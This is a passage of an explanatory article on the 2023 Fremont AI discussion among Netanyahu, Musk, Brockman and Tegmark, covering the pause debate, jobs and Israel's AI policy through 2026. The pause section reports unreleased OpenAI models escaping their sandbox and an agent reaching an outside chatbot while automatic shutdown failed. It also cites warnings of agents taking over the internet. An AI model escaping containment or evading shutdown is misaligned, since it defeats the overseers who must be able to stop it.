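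In those tests the specification came with the task, so they do not address the problem of defining safety. They also do not make today's chatbots provably safe. Tegmark and Omohundro considered neural networks, the technology behind every leading model, too messy to verify. They wanted AI to extract what a network had learned and rewrite it as ordinary code, but nobody has done that for a frontier model. They conceded that an AI might have to be an AGI before it could rewrite its own knowledge this way, which could be too late.

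### The argument over a pause

Tegmark raised the pause letter as a "friendly disagreement" with Brockman, who had not signed it. Brockman answered that a key part of the letter was not training GPT-5 for six months, and that OpenAI had no plans to train it anyway. His answer covered only OpenAI, but the letter was addressed to every laboratory.

Netanyahu sided with Brockman. "With all due respect to the pause button, we ain't going to get it", he said, and the only option was to "accelerate our own efforts". That advice fits badly with his fear that AI was moving too fast for societies to adapt. If every government followed it, they would end up in the competition that Tegmark had described.

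Tegmark said he had never expected the letter to cause an immediate pause and had wanted to bring the subject into the mainstream. *Elon Musk ‘didn’t think anyone would actually agree’ to A.I. pause* (Mollman, 2023) reports that Musk had already said much the same. Tegmark then noted that OpenAI's leaders accepted they might one day need to stop. He said he would have more trust in a promise to slow down a Tesla if he knew the car had brakes. He asked Brockman what would make OpenAI pause, and how it would resist commercial pressure to continue.

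Brockman doubted that a company would "stop all scaling" after seeing "something a little bit weird", and he named no criterion for stopping. He called for "maximum velocity efforts towards a good future". He also argued that capability and safety mostly go together, because customers hate it when a model makes things up, and a company that fixes the problem makes its product both better and safer.

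That holds for false answers but less well for agents. Customers want an agent that keeps trying when it meets an obstacle, and the same persistence helps it get past a security barrier. Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that OpenAI paused frontier training in the summer of 2026 after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox. It paused again in September after the agent reached the outside chatbot. Kahn (2026) explained in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that the security upgrades made after the earlier escape had not been enough.

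罗 writes that in the September case, OpenAI's monitors noticed the agent within 15 minutes, but training did not shut down automatically as the emergency plan required. Staff were unsure whether to stop it, and it ran for two and a half hours until someone stopped it manually. Tegmark had been right to ask about the mechanism for stopping as well as the intention to stop.

By then the heads of rival companies were calling for a slowdown. Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for one on 12 September 2026, and Musk and Altman quickly endorsed him. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reports that Altman had also talked to his staff about a voluntary pause with competitors, though agreement looked difficult. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no laboratory could responsibly keep scaling "at maximum speed for much longer",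 quoted in TechRepublic's *OpenAI Scientist Urges Safety Limits as AI Research Accelerates*.

On 30 November Brockman and Altman published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They still think building smarter AI is imperative, but they want laboratories to agree to limit how far superintelligence may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable. Before passing each limit, a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards, which is close to what Tegmark proposed in Fremont.

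They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, an idea that Pachocki had put forward a week earlier. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A score of 10 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely words, so a lower score is better. Kaplan objected that the measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game.

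Brockman had changed his mind less than the contrast with Fremont suggests. In May 2023 he co-wrote OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence*, which called for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems and suggested that developers might agree to limit how fast capabilities grew each year. A limit on the level of capability was new in 2026, and so was the fact that a company had twice stopped its own training.

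Tegmark's questions still have only partial answers. Brockman and Altman want the first limit to depend on whether people can monitor what models do, but they give no figure. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they also don't name anyone to check compliance or set a penalty for breaking the rules. They now agree with Tegmark about commercial pressure. OpenAI's September pause came "at a real competitive cost", and they want shared rules so that cautious companies do not fall behind. Netanyahu has so far been right that there would be no general pause, but he was wrong to doubt that anyone could slow down at all.

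### Jobs and concentrated wealth

Netanyahu called himself a "free market guy" but described a problem that he did not expect the market to solve. AI needs vast amounts of data, computing power and talent, which only a few companies and countries have. He feared that they would gather enormous wealth while AI destroyed more jobs than it created. The state would then have to guarantee a decent living for people who could not find work. He expected there to be enough money for this, but he had no plan for breaking up the monopolies or taxing them.

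He also worried about poorer countries. Israeli inventions such as drip irrigation had spread and benefited everybody, he said, but AI might widen the gap between "the haves and the have-nots".

Brockman said it was "far from obvious" that AI would create as many jobs as it removed, because earlier machines had mostly automated mechanical work, while AI could do creative work. He compared the question to asking what would happen to hunter-gatherers' jobs after the invention of farming, though JTA attributed the remark to Tegmark.

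Brockman said universal basic income, in which the government pays everyone a regular sum, might or might not help. He claimed that OpenAI had run the world's most comprehensive study of it. He probably meant a trial by OpenResearch, a non-profit that Altman backed, which gave 1,000 Americans $1,000 a month for three years. According to results published in 2024, recipients worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group who received $50 a month. The trial tested how people behave when they get extra money and can still find jobs, so it is not evidence of whether a country could pay everyone after most jobs had gone.

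Musk preferred the phrase "universal high income". In his best case, robots produce as much of everything as anyone wants, illness is curable and nobody has to work. He compared it to heaven, though he admitted he might wonder what to do with himself. He said the only scarcity left would be artificial, as with a painting that people value because a human made it.

That overlooks land, which robots cannot make in unlimited amounts, and it leaves open who would own the robots. Abundant production gives people a high income only if they own part of it or a government shares it out. Musk's heaven therefore depends on solving the monopoly problem Netanyahu had raised, and none of the three guests offered a solution.

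American employment figures give his fear limited support. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used payroll records and found that after generative AI came into wide use, there was a 13% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as software development. Employment of more experienced workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. Total employment was still rising, so AI had not destroyed more jobs than the economy created, but it may already have made it harder to find a first job in those fields.

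### How long they thought there was

Netanyahu said he would "like to think we have about six years" before facing the question of whether human or machine intelligence would spread into the cosmos. He was expressing a hope more than a forecast, and six years would have meant about September 2029.

The same year came up again when Brockman praised the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted AGI by 2029 and a merger of humans with machines in the 2030s. Rev's transcript switches speakers mid-passage and attributes the dates to Tegmark. All Israel News' *'2030 is when the merge happens,' OpenAI president tells Netanyahu* attributes them to Brockman, but presents Kurzweil's forecast as Brockman's own and changes "2030s" to 2030. Musk thought Kurzweil's date for AGI looked "almost exactly right".

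The date was in line with other forecasts in 2023. Tegmark and Omohundro noted that median forecasts on the prediction site Metaculus put AGI in 2027 or 2032, depending on the definition. Some later forecasts were bolder. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025 by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has superintelligence arriving around the end of 2027. The same month, the researcher Ege Erdil argued on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast that the full automation of work was still decades away. In September 2026, Amodei warned that within six to twelve months, groups of more capable agents might be able to take over the entire internet, 罗 reports.

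## How the event was received and what followed

Hundreds of demonstrators, most of them Hebrew speakers, were outside San José airport when Netanyahu's plane landed at 5:53 a.m. Others gathered at his hotel, at the Tesla factory and later in San Francisco's Union Square, where a plane towed a banner reading "Crime Minister Netanyahu". UnXeptable, a movement of Israeli expatriates who opposed the judicial overhaul, organised the protests. J. The Jewish News of Northern California (2023) called the day the Bay Area's largest protest of this kind since the group began holding them regularly in February.

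The Associated Press reported in *Netanyahu talks to Elon Musk in California about antisemitism on X* that Offir Gutelzon, a co-founder of UnXeptable, accused Netanyahu of "trying to show business as usual" while tearing his country apart. Many demonstrators also objected to his choice of host. Local Jewish leaders said Netanyahu had declined to meet them. In a letter quoted by JTA, they complained that Musk had "fanned the flames of antisemitism" and asked Netanyahu to press for better protection of minorities online.

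Musk told Netanyahu that people at Tesla had given him more pushback about this interview than about anything else he had ever done. He thought the judicial overhaul was the main reason.

The Associated Press report in Fortune called the event "sparsely attended" and put the live audience at around 700 to 800 viewers at one time. That figure excludes anyone who watched the recording afterwards.

### Antisemitism, bots and the courts

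Netanyahu raised antisemitism gently, saying he knew Musk opposed it and hoped Musk could find a way, within the limits of the First Amendment, to roll back hatred of any group. Musk replied that he was against attacking anybody. He said X received 100 to 200 million posts a day and could not check them in advance, but could make hateful posts less visible once users had reported them. Neither man mentioned the Anti-Defamation League, which Musk had been attacking that month.

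Netanyahu then asked whether X could stop large numbers of bots, or automated accounts, from making one hateful person look like millions. Musk said the only defence he could think of was "a small monthly payment" from every user. A bot costs perhaps a tenth of a cent, so a million cost about $1,000. At $3 a month each, they would cost $3 million a month, and their owner would also need many payment cards. That would deter a crank, though a government could still afford it. In October 2023 X began charging new users in New Zealand and the Philippines $1 a year to post, far short of Musk's plan.

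On the courts, Netanyahu began with Plato, who wanted philosophers to rule, then made the usual case against unelected judges. He said that when he took office, "there was a proposal put in, which I thought was bad". It would have let parliament overturn any court decision by a simple majority. He said he now wanted broad agreement on a small change to how Israel chooses its judges.

These two answers got the headlines instead of AI. The Jewish Chronicle reported that paying for X became the main story from the meeting, while in Israel the word "bad" caused even more fuss. Justice minister Yariv Levin, who had presented the overhaul, told a gathering in Jerusalem that he had no intention of cancelling it. Netanyahu's party, Likud, said he had criticised only the clause that let parliament override the courts. The transcript supports Likud on that point, but the strictly Orthodox parties in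 his coalition still wanted the clause and cared a great deal about it.

Netanyahu did not get the agreement he said he wanted. In March 2025 his coalition gave politicians more power over appointing judges, in a vote the opposition boycotted.

Israel National News misreported what Musk said about Iran. It wrote that Iran had politely asked him not to hold the meeting and that he had considered agreeing. In Rev's transcript, Musk says he turned on Starlink, his satellite internet service, over Iran with permission from the US State Department, and Iran's government sent him a letter of complaint that he found "Charles Dickens level polite". Rev's transcribers made mistakes, but they are unlikely to have misheard a whole anecdote.

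The same article reports that Musk said China had already created artificial superintelligence. In the transcript, he only describes what could happen if China created it.

### The verdicts

Globes called the meeting "pure public relations" because Musk's possible investments in Israel never came up and the conversation wandered from AI to favourite books and "Hava Nagila", a Jewish folk song that Musk said he could sing. These are fair complaints about parts of the first session. But the article left out the most substantial part of that session, Netanyahu's three tiers and Musk's claim that satellites could find dangerous data centres. It also did not cover the panel.

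Calcalist predicted a "flashy photo op" before the meeting, so it was judging Netanyahu's record more than anything he said in Fremont. It argued that Israel would become an AI power only through slower work, such as regaining investors' trust, improving schools, supporting universities and passing privacy and AI laws.

Two Israeli investors were also critical. Hennessey (2023) reported in *Tech leaders blast Netanyahu-Musk meeting* that Michael Eisenberg, a venture capitalist, noted that Netanyahu had met Musk before meeting the US president. Eisenberg took this as a sign that the heads of technology companies were now more powerful than world leaders. He also complained that Netanyahu had praised Israel's abilities without saying what he would do or how much he would spend. This was accurate, since Netanyahu gave no budget in either session.

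Erel Margalit, a former Labor member of parliament who invests in AI companies, told The Jerusalem Post that the judicial overhaul made Netanyahu "the least suitable candidate" to control AI. He feared Netanyahu would use AI against Israelis. His objection was about who should hold power, and would have applied whatever Netanyahu had said about AI.

The few who wrote about the panel disagreed about Netanyahu's part in it. Daniel called him "a remarkably level-headed critic" for his questions about monopolies and jobs. JTA wrote that he "sat on the sidelines" and got little sympathy when he asked about the gap between rich and poor. The transcript fits Daniel's view better. Netanyahu asked many of the questions that moved the discussion along, and Brockman agreed that it was important to counteract a "rich get richer phenomenon".

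People who already worried about AI risk judged the event differently, by whether a head of government understood the problem. Trazzi (2023) wrote *Israeli Prime Minister, Musk and Tegmark on AI Safety* on the day of the event, for readers interested in effective altruism. He found nothing "truly revolutionary" in the conversation, but was encouraged that Netanyahu seemed to take the risk seriously and to expect rapid progress in AI.

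Some of his readers were less hopeful. One feared that Netanyahu's interest in competition would do more harm than good by spreading powerful AI to more countries. Another replied that a small state with hostile neighbours had little choice but to acquire the next important weapon. An Israeli reader warned that Netanyahu's words had little connection with his actions, and that none of his governments had tried to deal with global catastrophic risks.

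### Four days later at the United Nations

Netanyahu addressed the UN General Assembly on 22 September. Most of the speech was about Iran and a possible peace with Saudi Arabia, but he ended with AI, "largely reprising what he told tech mogul Elon Musk", as JTA put it. Digital Watch's *Imagine world of AI* noted that he stood out among the leaders for his attention to digital issues. The table compares his remarks in Fremont with the official text of the speech, *PM Netanyahu's Address to the UN General Assembly*.

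| Subject | Fremont, 18 September | United Nations, 22 September |
|---|---|---|
| Moses | A choice between "a blessing and a curse" | The same choice, at the start and end of the speech |
| Time to adapt | Centuries for farming, "maybe a century" for industry, "just but a few years" for AI | Centuries, "decades" and "but a few years" |
| Harm to society | "The disruption of democracy, the manipulation of minds, crimes" | The same dangers, plus lost jobs and the hacking of essential systems |
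| War | AI-driven wars "that go uncontrollable" | AI-driven wars on "an unimaginable scale" |
| Loss of control | "Machines will control humans as opposed to the other way around" | "Self-taught machines could eventually control humans instead of the other way around" |
| Benefits | Longer lives, robots for the elderly, no traffic jams, an end to scarcity | All of these, plus personalised education, clean energy and space exploration |
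| What to do | Agreement among friendly states, deterrence between rivals, policing of everyone else | The leading nations must act "quickly" and "together" |

The guests in Fremont probably had little influence on this speech. Netanyahu told his version of the Moses story and described AI's dangers and benefits within the first five minutes there, so he had almost certainly prepared this material beforehand. Two of the speech's additions, lost jobs and personalised education, did come up during the panel. But Tegmark said on stage that Netanyahu had shown him a list of AI's benefits before they began, and education may already have been on it.

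Netanyahu was less specific at the UN, where he did not mention "mutually assured chaos", a code of conduct or how to find secret data centres. In Fremont he had worried that a few countries would control AI and leave the rest behind, but at the UN he predicted that "a handful of nations" would lead its development and said proudly that Israel was already among them.

### The invitation to Israel

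At the end of the panel, Netanyahu invited his guests to Israel to continue the conversation with more of their colleagues and a few national leaders. He wanted to discuss a strategy that would start with like-minded states and then extend to the rest of the world.

Nineteen days later, on 7 October 2023, Hamas-led gunmen killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took about 250 hostages. Israel's war in Gaza killed tens of thousands of Palestinians over the next two years. The war would have disrupted almost any plan Netanyahu had made in September, and there is no public sign that he held the larger meeting.

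Musk went to Israel on 27 November, for reasons other than AI. Twelve days earlier he had endorsed a post on X that accused Jewish communities of promoting hatred of white people, and several large advertisers had since left the platform. Netanyahu showed him Kfar Aza, a kibbutz that Hamas had attacked, and they spoke live on X again, mainly about the war.

Netanyahu and Musk stayed in touch. In December 2025 Netanyahu called Musk from Florida to discuss AI development in Israel, and the transport minister and the head of Israel's new AI directorate joined the call, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk talks with Netanyahu about turning Israel into global AI leader* (2025). They also talked about Tesla and a law on self-driving vehicles. Netanyahu said that Musk had accepted an invitation to a transport conference the following March, according to *Netanyahu* (2025), a news item on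 the blog Awesome Capital. These topics were closer to those of a trade visit than to the discussion of international strategy Netanyahu had proposed in Fremont.

In September 2026, three years after the Fremont conversation, Netanyahu planned to visit Musk in Texas. *Netanyahu cuts US trip to hours in New York* (Eichner, 2026) reported that he cancelled after an Israeli team had travelled there to prepare. The journey was complicated because his aircraft could not reach Texas without refuelling.

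Musk and Tegmark continued to warn about AI. Musk supported SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, while his company built some of the world's largest AI data centres. Tegmark, who had asked for a six-month pause in 2023, went further in October 2025, when his institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it.

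### Agreements among like-minded states

In November 2023, Israel joined an international effort of the kind Netanyahu wanted when it signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain, along with 27 other countries and the European Union. The signatories accepted that the most capable AI models could cause catastrophic harm and agreed to cooperate on the risks. China, one of the rival powers Netanyahu expected to be harder to persuade, also signed. Britain had announced the summit in June, three months before Netanyahu met Musk, so the Fremont event did not cause it.

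Pax Silica, a later US-led partnership to secure the supply of chips, minerals and energy for AI, looks more like Netanyahu's club of friendly, technically advanced states. Israel presented its AI strategy alongside the partnership's summit in June 2026, according to *Israel’s New AI Directorate Is an Opening for the U.S* (2026), a policy brief from the Washington think tank FDD that urged closer cooperation with Israel. A secure supply of chips helps the members build AI faster, whereas the agreement Netanyahu described in Fremont was also supposed to limit AI's dangers.

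### The national AI policy

Netanyahu told the panel that he intended to announce a national AI policy "in a few months". Israel's innovation and justice ministries published one in December 2023, but they had already released a draft the year before. They recommended leaving regulation to the existing authority in each field and using flexible measures such as standards, rather than passing a single broad AI law. This was a policy for regulating AI, not the plan Netanyahu had outlined on stage to transform health, education, transport and the rest of the economy.

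Israel also had a spending programme before the Fremont conversation. According to the State Comptroller, the government approved its first phase in August 2021 and the second in February 2023, with up to 500 million shekels for the years to 2026.

Newspapers had expected Netanyahu to announce the directorate in September 2023, but it took two years. On 21 September 2025 the government announced a new AI unit in the Prime Minister's Office, with 120 million shekels (about $36 million) for 2025 and 2026 (Xinhua's *Israel launches national AI council to boost innovation, security* (2025)). In October Netanyahu's office chose Erez Askal (spelled Eskel in some reports) to lead it. Askal is a reserve brigadier general who had commanded Unit 9900, which analyses satellite images and maps for military intelligence. Calcalist's *Netanyahu’s office takes direct control of Israel’s AI policy* noted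 that the office appointed him without an open competition.

The cabinet approved a national AI programme on 16 June 2026, almost 33 months after the panel. Israel National News reported that Netanyahu promised to make Israel "a global AI superpower, just as we did with cyber". The Jerusalem Post judged that Israel was behind in AI outside cybersecurity and trying to catch up. In August, with an election approaching, Netanyahu held a ceremony to launch the programme (Israel National News, *Netanyahu launches national AI program*, 2026).

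A week later, Globes' *Israel AI Directorate unveils modest national plan* reported that the plan was the fourth national AI plan from a Netanyahu government in seven years. The first three had achieved little.

| Who led the plan | Proposed spending | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Isaac Ben-Israel and Eviatar Matania, from 2018 | 10 billion shekels | Repeated elections delayed it, and the government dropped it |
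| Orna Berry, from late 2020 | 5 billion shekels | The government adopted a few recommendations, with a budget of 1 billion |
| Jacob Nagel, 2025 | 25 billion shekels over five years | The directorate replaced it with a more cautious plan |
| Erez Askal, 2026 | 3 billion shekels for 2026 | The directorate had published no breakdown by August |

Globes attributes the directorate to a 2025 dispute between Netanyahu's circle and the forum of government agencies that had previously run AI policy, and does not mention Fremont. The directorate was also under discussion before the event, so one can reasonably say, at most, that the visit encouraged Netanyahu, who told his guests that they were "stimulating" him.

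Askal's plan included 30 hours of AI lessons a year for pupils in two school grades, a quantum computer and an effort to bring 100 scientists home, three of whom had agreed. He also wanted up to 100,000 of Nvidia's newest processors. Israel's only civilian supercomputer had about 4,000 processors. At $135,000 each, 100,000 would cost $13.5 billion, more than ten times the directorate's budget for the year. Globes reported that officials would probably settle for 3,000 to 6,000, while encouraging private companies to buy tens of thousands.

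Electricity was another obstacle. Askal's targets include two gigawatts of power for AI, 20 times the power of the data centre Musk had described to Netanyahu. But the electricity regulator had paused approvals of new data-centre connections for four months while it reconsidered its policy.

Netanyahu's earlier worry about concentrated power reappeared in the programme in a narrower form. The directorate wanted an Israeli language model so that a foreign government, or a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, could not suddenly cut off the country's access to AI.

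Netanyahu's worry about losing control of AI is harder to find in what followed. In November 2026, Askal told a conference that whoever controlled AI would "control the switch of states", according to i24NEWS's *Israel's AI chief* (2026). He called for trustworthy AI, clear responsibility for its results and protection against cyberattacks. A new national institute would start with practical problems such as fourth-grade mathematics and traffic on Highway 6, and aim to put five of its first ten solutions into use within a year. i24NEWS mentions no work on superintelligence or on agreements to restrain it.

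Eisenberg, who had complained in 2023 that Netanyahu offered no plan, was now his personal adviser and promoted the directorate on social media. Likud chose the technology entrepreneur Oren Dobronsky as a candidate and said he would be responsible for AI in the next government. The Haaretz columnist Esther Solomon wrote that the choice showed desperation and "Elon Muskophilia". De Giovannangeli (2026) translated her column into Italian in *Israele, Netanyahu si aggrappa alla "Elon Muskofilia"*.

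Netanyahu may not be able to carry out the programme. Israel voted on 27 October 2026, and on 6 December the opposition politician Gadi Eisenkot told the president that he had formed a government, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Israel Election 2026 Live Updates* (2026). If parliament approves the government, Eisenkot will replace Netanyahu as prime minister and decide what happens to the directorate.
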